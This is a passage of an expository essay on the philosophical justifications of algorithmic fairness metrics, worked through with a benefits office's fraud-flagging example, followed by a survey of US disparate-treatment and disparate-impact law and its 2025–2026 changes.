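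Heidari and colleagues define U as the gap between what a person gets from the system and what she ought to get given J. People with the same J ought to get the same thing, so the formula reduces to comparing what they do get, which in the benefits office is a flag or no flag. If nothing about a claimant could justify a difference in the risk of a flag, J is the same for everyone, so the formula gives demographic parity. If J is whether the file is faulty, the formula compares claimants with faulty files only with each other, and does the same for those without, which gives equal error rates.

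| What justifies a difference (J) | What people should have equal prospects of (U) | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A flag | Demographic parity |
| Whether the file is faulty | A flag | Equal error rates |
| The software's verdict | A file that turns out to be faulty | Predictive parity |
| Nothing | A mistake of either kind | Equal accuracy |

Heidari and colleagues point out a flaw in the last row: equal accuracy counts a mistake in a person's favour the same as a mistake against her. The office's software is wrong about 20% of claimants in A and 10% in B, but those figures combine people it wrongly flagged with people it wrongly cleared.

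Predictive parity requires changing both J and U, so that J is the software's verdict and U is the truth about the file. Heidari and colleagues give an example where this makes sense. Students on an online course must wait a year to retake an oral exam if they fail it, so software predicts from their study habits whether they are ready. The prediction is only advice, and the students care about passing. They are also plausibly responsible for the habits behind the prediction. Students with the same prediction should then be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

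A flag in the benefits office starts an investigation rather than offering advice, so the flag is itself the burden, and the office doesn't make the files faulty. A supporter of predictive parity could say instead that people under investigation should face the same risk that the investigation is for nothing, whatever their group. That is reasonable, but it ignores how likely a blameless person was to be investigated in the first place.

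Heidari and colleagues use the formula to reinterpret the impossibility theorems. Equal error rates and predictive parity rest on different assumptions about what justifies a burden. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so satisfying both metrics is often unnecessary. This is convincing when a system distributes only one benefit or burden. But an office may impose several burdens, and a claimant could think that only a real error justifies a demand for repayment, while good evidence of an error justifies a phone call.

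The formula also compares averages, which can hide large differences within a group. The 20% risk for blameless claimants in A could be 40% for the half with irregular working hours and zero for the rest. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that metrics of this kind therefore can't be applications of the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness, which requires individuals with equal claims to have equal chances. Selecting files by lottery would meet this requirement but would be a poor way to find the faulty ones.

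### Equality of opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity is the ideal of "careers open to talents". Anyone may apply for a position, and the selectors consider only what is relevant to doing it well. It appeals to people because nobody loses out through a selector's prejudice. It restricts what goes into a decision and does not compare results, so it implies none of the group metrics. Heidari and colleagues equate it with removing sensitive features such as race from the data. The benefits office would only have to delete claimants' groups and surnames and use one cut-off for everybody, even if blameless claimants in group A were still more than twice as likely to be investigated.

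Critics usually object that formal equality ignores how people came by their qualifications. If prejudice keeps women out of universities, an employer who demands a degree from everyone still satisfies formal equality. Similarly, if the benefits office prints its forms in one language, claimants who read that language badly will make more errors, but formal equality places no requirement on the forms.

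John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. Heidari and colleagues derive a requirement of equal error rates from this principle by assuming that the true outcome captures everything a person is accountable for. On that assumption, the office should equalize the two groups' false positive rates while keeping their true positive rates equal.

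Heidari and colleagues derive demographic parity from the same Rawlsian formula by assuming that everyone is equally deserving, so we can't derive a metric from Rawls's view without first deciding what J is. His view also requires that J not depend on a person's circumstances. If claimants in A make more errors because the forms are badly translated, defining J as "the file is faulty" violates that condition, and equal error rates no longer follow from his view.

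In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) doubts more broadly that Rawls's principles apply to a single decision about bail or policing. Rawls wrote them for the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. A welfare system might belong to the basic structure, but one office's choice of cut-off probably does not. So it's safer to say that requiring equal error rates borrows the form of Rawls's principle than to say that Rawls supports it.

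Luck egalitarianism is the view that inequalities due to unchosen circumstances are unjust and those due to responsible choice are not. Luck egalitarians are suspicious even of effort, because circumstances affect how hard people try. The economist John Roemer proposed measuring a person's effort by her rank among people in the same circumstances. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On Rawls's view, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects. On Roemer's view, Alice's prospects should equal Ben's, because she ranks first among the women and he ranks first among the men. Alice may therefore get a better job than Bob.

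Heidari and colleagues derive predictive parity from this view by treating the software's verdict as the measure of effort. There are only two verdicts, so they count only two ranks. But the office flags 32% of A and 16% of B, so some people in B aren't flagged even though they have the same rank within their group as flagged people in A. If we take Roemer's ranks literally and treat the flag as the burden, people at each rank must have the same risk of being flagged in both groups. The office must then flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

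Under luck egalitarianism, the office should therefore flag the same share of each group if the whole difference in error rates between A and B is due to circumstance. The best objection is Bob's complaint that he has as much education as Alice and did nothing to make hers harder to get. Blameless claimants in B have a similar complaint, because equal flagging would put many more of them under investigation. In a harsher example from Binns, men reoffend more than women, and a prison system that detains equal shares of both may keep some women locked up longer although they are less likely to reoffend.

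### Equality of resources

Dworkin also had a theory of what equality requires. In "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" (1981), he imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up an island by auction. Everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction ends when nobody would prefer another person's bundle of goods to her own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test.

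After the auction, some people work harder or take more risks, and they are allowed to keep what they gain. Others have a disability or less marketable talents. To decide what this second group is owed, Dworkin asked how much insurance people would have bought against such misfortunes if everyone had faced the same risk and had the same amount to spend. He proposed taxes and payments that imitate that insurance. He wanted people's shares to depend on their ambitions, meaning what they choose to do with their lives, but not on their endowments, meaning the talents and handicaps they happen to have.

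No standard fairness metric follows from this, for three reasons. First, Dworkin's theory applies to a person's whole share of resources over time, and an investigation is only one event in that period. Second, the envy test compares individuals' complete bundles, whereas the metrics compare average rates between groups. Third, the formula would express the theory only if J were ambition alone, but no office records ambition, and a faulty file may result from carelessness, poor schooling or both.

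The office could still use the theory. Its staff could ask how much insurance claimants would buy against a needless investigation if they all faced the same risk and had the same means. Someone who lives from payment to payment would probably insure against a three-month delay. The office might therefore keep paying people during investigations, or compensate those it investigates needlessly. Either policy would help blameless claimants in both groups without anyone having to choose a metric, though it would not reduce the extra suspicion that falls on group A.

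### What a blameless claimant deserves

Desert, which is what a person is due because of something she did or is, probably supports equal error rates less than it appears to. Investigating a claimant who has done nothing wrong appears undeserved, but a check is not a punishment. Airports search every passenger's bags, and few honest travellers think they deserve an exemption. Similarly, if the office checked every file, blameless claimants could complain that it was wasting their time, but hardly that they had earned the right to be left alone.

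Desert applies to investigations when they involve something like a penalty, such as a stopped payment or an accusation that the neighbours hear about. Innocent people do not deserve this treatment, even if the office imposes it at the same rate in both groups. So desert gives the office a reason to make investigations less punitive before it compares rates.

Desert also depends on blame, and a faulty file is not always anyone's fault. Suppose 50 claimants in each group lied, and all the other faulty files are honest mistakes. If the software catches lies and mistakes at the same rate, it flags 280 of the 950 claimants in A who told the truth (29.5%) and 120 of the 950 in B (12.6%). A supporter of desert should compare these figures instead of the 20% and 8.9% that the office gets by treating honest mistakes as guilt. But the office can seldom tell from a file whether someone lied, so it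 may be unable to calculate the metric that fits desert.

Predicted acts are a more serious problem for a justification based on desert. A claimant has already filled in her form, so her file is either faulty or not, even if the office doesn't know which. A defendant with a COMPAS score has not yet committed the crime the score predicts. If he would commit it, that may be a reason to stop him, but he cannot deserve detention now for something he hasn't done. For predicted acts, equal error rates groups people by what they had not yet done when the court decided, so it needs a justification other than desert.

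Heidari and colleagues give an example that seems to suggest otherwise. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, and it treats them alike whether or not they crash, because crashing is mostly a matter of luck. But drunk drivers have done something they knew was dangerous, whereas a defendant may get a high score partly because his friends have criminal records. Risk can be a basis for desert when a person knowingly creates it, but not when software infers it from other people's behaviour.

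*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) reports a related point by the philosopher David Miller. He argued that whether a candidate deserves a job cannot depend on statistics about her group, although it may depend on statistics about her own past work. Most predictive systems would fail Miller's test, since they learn from other people's records. An employer can still reject someone because of a prediction without claiming that she deserved to be rejected.

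Truong and colleagues avoid these difficulties by using "deservingness" to mean only that a person has some feature that warrants an outcome, such as a need, a right or merit. They leave open whether anyone truly deserves anything. This definition makes the formula usable for generative AI, where there is often no true outcome to use as J. If the benefits office set up a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, J could be the question, and people who asked the same thing in different dialects should be equally likely to get a correct answer.

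For benefits, need may be a better justification than desert. In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga applies the ideas of the philosopher Michael Walzer to software that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud checks. Walzer thought that each kind of good should be distributed by its own standard, which depends on what the good means to a community, and that it is unjust when, say, wealth determines who gets medical care. Wielinga assumes that the standard for social security is need. Wrongly withholding something a person needs is a very serious harm, so the benefits office should prioritize avoiding false positives, and the standard metric closest to that priority is equal false positive rates.

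The argument gives a stronger reason for reducing false positives than for equalising them. An office with false positive rates of 5% in A and 2% in B would serve need much better than one with 9% in both. Wielinga also notes that fraud software distributes suspicion and emotional harm along with money, and different standards may apply to these. If the office kept paying people during an investigation, need would matter less in deciding who gets flagged.

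### Priority and sufficiency

An office can make two rates equal by making one group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The benefits office would do this if it investigated another 100 blameless people in B just to match the rate in A. This would be an improvement by the standard of equal false positive rates, although nobody in A would gain anything.

People who give priority to the worse off would reject it. In their view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is, and there is no value in equality for its own sake. Heidari and colleagues use a strict version, which chooses the system h that makes the worst-off group's average result as good as possible:

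maximise over h: min over G of E(U | G)

They tested this on data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, assuming that a high crime prediction hurts a neighbourhood. A standard method for equalising errors between mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods soon closed the gap in errors but left the disadvantaged group's average welfare very low. Their own method left larger gaps in errors but produced higher welfare for that group. Because they invented the welfare scores, the experiment shows only that equalising errors can hurt the people it is meant to help, not that it usually does.

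In the benefits office, priority supports the other repair, which lowers the false positive rate in A to match B's but misses about 129 faulty files in A. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who loses money because of the missed errors. If the money would have gone to people poorer than anyone in group A, priority could support keeping the software as it is. The main difficulty with the view is that applying it requires a measure of how well off everyone is, including people the software never assesses. A group's average is a poor substitute, since many people in B may be poorer than many in A.

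Sufficientarians think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn this into a floor for each group:

m(G) > c, for every group G

where m(G) is how well the system performs for the group and c is the level that counts as enough. Suppose the office promises to leave at least 85% of blameless claimants in each group alone. It spares 91% in B but only 80% in A, so it has to do better in A and has no reason to change anything in B.

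Himmelreich and colleagues designed the floor for small groups, where rates are unreliable. They calculate that six attributes, such as sex, ethnicity and nationality, can divide a population into 2,592 subgroups. Their "optimist" presumes that a system is fair until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until they do. With 800 blameless claimants in A, the margin of error is about two points, so even the optimist concludes that the office has missed its floor. A subgroup of 20 blameless claimants with the same 80% rate has a margin of about 15 points, so only the optimist would pass the office. Since the office can stop people's income, the pessimist's rule seems more appropriate, and it gives the office a reason to collect more data on small groups.

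A floor permits any inequality above it. If the office had promised only 75%, both groups would pass, and blameless people in A would still be investigated more than twice as often. Someone also has to choose c, and an office that chooses its own floor is likely to choose one it already meets.

### Trusting the data

Two people can hold the same view of equality and still want different metrics because they disagree about what the data measure. In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian separate the qualities that a decision should depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that stand in for them. They contrast two assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data measure those qualities roughly accurately. "We're all equal" means that the groups do not really differ in those qualities, so any difference in the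 data comes from how people collected them or from earlier discrimination.

Someone who trusts the data will want people with similar records to be treated alike, and will accept that one group gets more flags if it has more faulty files. Someone who thinks the groups are really equal will see the extra flags as a sign that the data are distorted, and will ask for demographic parity. Either policy does harm if its assumption is false.

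Suppose half of the 200 recorded faults in A are not real errors, because the form can't accommodate the way people in that group write their names. The base rate is then 10% in both groups. If the software flags these false errors as readily as real ones, only 80 of its 320 flags in A are correct (25%, not 50%), and it flags 240 of the 900 truly blameless claimants (27%, not 20%). The same software that seemed to satisfy predictive parity when judged by recorded faults fails it badly when judged by real errors.

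The office could test this suspicion by having someone recheck a sample of files. The assumption that "we're all equal" is harder to test when it concerns a quality like honesty. Immigrants who struggle with the forms may be just as honest as other claimants but make more real errors, so accurate data on errors would be misleading about honesty. Some people also use "we're all equal" as a moral principle, meaning that the office should disregard a real difference because past injustice caused it. An audit can't refute that principle, and the office should not present it as a finding about the data.

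### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness does not require satisfying most group metrics, because a perfectly fair algorithm can violate them. Real algorithms are too controversial to use as examples of a perfectly fair algorithm, so he invents one.

Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms.

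Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| People the algorithm predicts will be heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
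| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It fails ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers. The exception is calibration, which it satisfies because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. The error rates differ because room A contains clearer cases. Most coins in room B are close to 50%, so even the best predictor is often wrong about them.

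Hedden is careful about how much this proves. He admits that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and affect how people live, and that violating a metric may be evidence of unfairness. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, since a calibrated algorithm might still use information it shouldn't. His subject is predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and he is open to using different cut-offs for different groups when deciding whom to jail, or to changing the society that produced the difference in risk.

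The formula helps explain why the coin algorithm seems fair. Hedden's readers take J to be the number on the coin, and people with the same number get the same prediction in both rooms. Nobody would choose the result of the later flip as J, because it is pure luck. The case for equal error rates is stronger when the outcome is something a person has done. A claimant who filled in her form correctly before the software processed it can reasonably object if the office groups her with people who merely looked equally risky. A defendant who might reoffend falls between these two cases.

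### Replies to Hedden

Viganò and colleagues reply that people differ from coins. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to use other defendants' records. They compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium by her own accidents, and the other by the accidents of people of her age and sex. They think the second insurer wrongs her by failing to treat her as an individual, although a strong enough benefit can outweigh this wrong. For example, a doctor should use group statistics to save a patient's life. They suggest that an institution that relies on group statistics may also have to keep the harm of its mistakes proportionate between groups, and that equal error rates could be the way to do so.

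This blocks the inference from coins to COMPAS, but it doesn't establish that any metric is necessary, as Viganò and colleagues acknowledge. The idea of treating people as individuals also faces a long-standing objection, which Binns sets out. An employer who stops rejecting smokers and instead tests every applicant still has to generalise from other people's test scores to predict how this applicant will work. On this view, the complaint against group statistics is really that they are too crude.

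Hedden's second version of his case is harder for Viganò and colleagues to answer. The algorithm can use any features of real people to predict any behaviour, as long as its scores are accurate, and only the assignment of people to rooms is random. Such an algorithm might well have learned from other people's records. It can violate the same metrics, but it still seems to do nobody an injustice because of her room.

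Critics therefore do better to object to the random assignment of people to rooms. Deborah Hellman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such objections. Lazar and Stone argue that when past injustice makes a model less accurate for a disadvantaged group, using it without trying to improve it reinforces the injustice. Grant points out that poor people often lack the evidence that would distinguish them from riskier people in the same neighbourhood. Neither problem can arise for people in randomly assigned rooms. Hedden can correctly answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all algorithms. But the claim that matters to the benefits office is a narrower one about decisions involving real social groups, which the coin example doesn't settle.

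*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, by Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, holds, as Bothmann and colleagues do, that fairness concerns decisions, not predictions. Hellman's entry illustrates why this matters: if COMPAS scores determined who got helpful services instead of who went to jail, the extra false positives among Black defendants would no longer seem unfair to them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further, arguing that an algorithm's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so one has to examine the organisation that uses it. An office that accepts this can still calculate its false positive rates, provided it also finds out what happens to people after the algorithm flags them.

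Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, agrees with Hedden that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. According to Hellman's entry, Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error for each group. If a needless investigation does more damage to people in one group, the office should demand stronger evidence before investigating them. Long's view can therefore justify different cut-offs based on how much harm a mistake does, rather than how often mistakes happen.

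Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly hold that a decision-maker should care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a first sign that it does not. The benefits office makes four false positives for every false negative in both groups, so it passes. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio was 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Hellman proposed this comparison in earlier work but warns that the ratio also depends on base rates, so a difference suggests unequal care without proving it. The result also depends on whether one divides the numbers of errors or their rates. Hedden's list uses the rates, and on that version the office fails, with a ratio of 1 in A and 0.44 in B.

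### Whether calibration survives

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score is evidence of different things in different groups. Elzayn and Goldin add the practical point that if a score of 40% means a higher risk in group A than in group B, an investigator who wants to find errors has an incentive to treat people differently by group whenever she can see their group.

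*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. People do not ordinarily think a hiring process is biased just because the same assessment predicts slightly different things for different groups of applicants, and it is hard to see why software should meet a higher standard. If that is right, an office may adjust scores afterwards to counteract a difference in false positive rates.

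Hu (2025) doubts that calibration does what Hedden wants it to do. A score calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for young women or for women who rent their homes. Only a perfectly accurate score would mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to. Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness also supports this doubt. But these results are stronger objections to treating calibration as sufficient for fairness than to treating it as necessary, so an office can still require it for the groups that matter most.

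Calibration can also conflict with formal equality of opportunity. Hedden imagines coins without labels. All anyone knows is that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, so the only calibrated score is one based on the room. In such a case, he would rather give up blindness to groups than calibration. A claimant whose score was high only because of her group would probably disagree, and could cite the standard case of people investigated for their surnames.

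The philosopher Benjamin Eva requires only that the gap between two groups' average scores match the gap between their base rates. Every calibrated score has this property, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Eva argues that it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. In her entry, Hellman gives the airport as a counterexample, because most people think it is fair to treat everyone there as equally risky.

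### Complaints that compare and complaints that do not

The formula produces only comparative measures, which assess how one group fares relative to another. Hellman's entry contrasts these with non-comparative complaints, a distinction it takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. We sometimes need to know how others fare to tell what a person is due, but a non-comparative complaint doesn't depend on that. If the benefits office flagged half of the blameless claimants in each group, the false positive rates would be equal, but everyone wrongly flagged would still have a complaint.

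Hellman discusses several non-comparative complaints about algorithms:

- the system is inaccurate, or makes a mistake about a particular person;
- it judges people by generalisations about groups;
- a machine makes a decision that a human should make;
- nobody can explain the result.

She notes that some philosophers would call these matters of justice and keep "fairness" for comparisons. The choice makes little difference to the office, which has to answer the complaints either way.

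A mistake can also become worse when other institutions repeat it. Creel and Hellman consider a bank whose data happen to include several defaulters named Jamila, so its software rejects a reliable borrower with that name. They think one arbitrary rejection is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every bank uses the same software or trains on the same data, because she then can't borrow anywhere. Comparing error rates within one bank would not reveal this. The benefits office would need to know whether the tax and housing offices also use its software, since all three could investigate a claimant whose file is unusual but correct.

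Michelson's main example is software that sets prices. Rival sellers' programs may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers, which hurts customers in every group. He recommends that designers decide which area of life a system belongs to, list the harms it could do there, and only then choose a metric for each harm. In the benefits office, the list would include late payments and unexplained accusations as well as the unequal risk between A and B. A limit on the total number of blameless people under investigation would address a harm that no comparison between the groups can measure.

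## What the law settles and what it leaves open

Anti-discrimination law forbids some systems that would satisfy a fairness metric. An American employer may not give men and women different pass marks on a hiring test, even if that would equalise the error rates. A European insurer may not charge men more than women for car insurance, even if men cause more accidents. But the main anti-discrimination laws of the United States and the European Union do not require any of the metrics, so an organisation that obeys these laws usually still has to choose a metric.

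Much of the remaining choice depends on how courts interpret words such as "discriminate", "necessary" and "fairly". In Dworkin's terms, a law that uses these words appeals to a concept, while a ban on separate pass marks lays down a particular conception.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Both kinds of case usually have three stages, but the burden of proof differs between the two kinds.

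| Stage | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, such as that she was qualified but the employer rejected her and kept looking | The applicant proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact |
| 2 | The employer gives a legitimate reason, but does not have to prove it | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
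| 3 | The applicant proves that the reason is a pretext for discrimination | The applicant proves that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact |

The left-hand column comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) and later Supreme Court cases. The right-hand column follows the statute as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch.

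An employer can't defend an openly discriminatory rule by giving a reason for it, even an accurate one. The Los Angeles water department made its female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the department, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. Hedden would rather give up blindness to groups than calibration, but the ruling leaves employers little room to make that choice.

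Disparate impact began as an interpretation of the word "discriminate". Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the lack of intent did not matter, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. A later ruling made workers prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the statute.

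The requirement to identify a "particular practice" could hinder a challenge to software that combines hundreds of inputs. But Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts cannot be analyzed separately.

### The four-fifths rule

The statute doesn't define how large a disparity must be. In 1978, four federal agencies offered a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer has these results:

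| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer fails. Four-fifths of 50% is 40%, so it would have passed with 40 women.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable when the number of applicants is very small or very large. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 60%, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 80%. An employer that selects 50% of 20,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 84%, although 800 more women would have been selected at the men's rate and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts often use tests of statistical significance instead.

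The result also depends on what counts as being selected, so an organisation could pass or fail with the same decisions. The benefits office leaves alone 68% of claimants in A and 84% in B. The ratio is 81%, so the office would pass if the rule applied to benefits and being left alone counted as selection. It would fail if being flagged counted instead, because it flags twice as large a share of A as of B.

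The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity, but an employer that fails it can still win by showing that its test is job-related, an exception that demographic parity doesn't include. An employer can also be liable even when its final results satisfy the rule. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence, because the exam had denied an opportunity to the Black candidates who failed it.

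### Different cut-offs for different groups

A simple way to equalise error rates is to treat the same score differently in different groups. The method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for equalised odds does this, sometimes using random selection. In the example of the benefits office's three-level score, if the office investigates everyone who scores 40% or more, the false positive rate is 14.5% in A and 7.1% in B. To bring A down to B's rate, the office could investigate everyone in A who scores 80% but only about a third of those who score 40%, chosen at random. A claimant in B who scores 40% would then be certain to be investigated, although she would probably not be if she belonged to A.

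That looks like disparate treatment. For hiring tests, Congress removed any doubt in 1991 by forbidding employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It wanted to end "race-norming", in which employment agencies ranked applicants only against others of the same race. Roemer's proposal to compare people's ranks within their own circumstances is therefore unlawful for these tests if the circumstances are race or sex. The ban imposes one conception of fairness, and an employer can't avoid it by arguing that another is better.

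Changing the results of a neutral test can be unlawful too. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

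Designing a system with groups in mind is easier to defend. The Court in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The third stage of a disparate-impact case also depends on employers being able to look for a practice with less impact, which requires comparing groups. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that removing a biased feature or correcting unrepresentative data gives nobody a preference, even if the designer was thinking about race. Hellman defends using group membership to decide which other facts count, for instance when frequent moves predict default in one group but not in another. This is riskier, because two people from different groups with the same record could receive different scores.

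Emily Black and colleagues point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. An employer could choose the one with the smallest disparity and apply it to everyone with a single cut-off, without giving any applicant a different score because of her race.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Choosing a less discriminatory model could therefore count as intentional discrimination, depending on the employer's reason. But one of the authorities the office cites is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, so this view is not settled law. An employer is safest if it can justify a design change without mentioning the racial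 totals, for example by showing that the feature it removed did not predict performance.

The Supreme Court has also upheld some open preferences. *Weber* (1979) allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, and *Johnson* (1987) allowed a county to promote a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidelines on such plans in June 2026. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this did not reverse either decision. But employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

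### The executive order and equal opportunity

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the National Association of Realtors). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review pending cases that relied on them. The order's opponents also believe in equal opportunity, so the dispute is partly about what equal opportunity requires.

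The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion gives the fullest argument for the government's side. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If employers can be liable for the impact alone, they have a reason to manage how many people of each race they hire and promote, and some people will lose jobs or promotions because of their race. The best example is New Haven, where firefighters who had done well on a promotion exam lost their chance of promotion when the city discarded the results. The Office concludes that disparate impact should serve only as evidence of hidden intent. It therefore presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job.

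The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. It objects that the order pushes agencies to drop cases and ask courts to lift settlements that victims have won. In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal agencies say that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of Title VII for years without finding that they conflict. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

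The government and its critics would both condemn an employer who chose a pointless test in order to keep Black people out. They disagree about an employer who chose such a test without meaning to exclude anyone. The government thinks this employer has not discriminated, while its critics object that the applicants have still lost a fair chance of a job for no good reason, whatever the employer intended.

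The critics have the better argument about pointless requirements. Requiring a diploma that does not predict performance violates the meritocratic ideal of "careers open to talents", whatever the employer's motive. The government's argument is stronger when a test does predict performance, because an employer may abandon the test if defending it in court would be expensive, harming the people who did well on it. A strict but cheap way of proving that a test is job-related would meet both concerns, but the opinion instead lowers the standard of proof.

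The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute. In 1991, Congress required employers to prove business necessity, but a presumption that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the Constitution requires a narrower reading. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court might extend that reasoning to employment, but courts do not have to follow the opinion in the meantime.

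### What federal agencies have changed

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which could include an American benefits office. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June 2026. The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so they had relied on the agencies to enforce the disparate-impact rules. An office therefore has to check the rules of whichever agency funds it.

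An office still needs to count outcomes by race after these changes. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the Attorney General's own July 2025 guidance recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The government wanted to find neutral criteria that stand in for race, and an organisation needs the same figures to find them whether it worries about too much or too little attention to race.

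In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex. In October, it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, will probably be rescinded next. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Employers should check whether that rule has been issued before relying on the guidelines.

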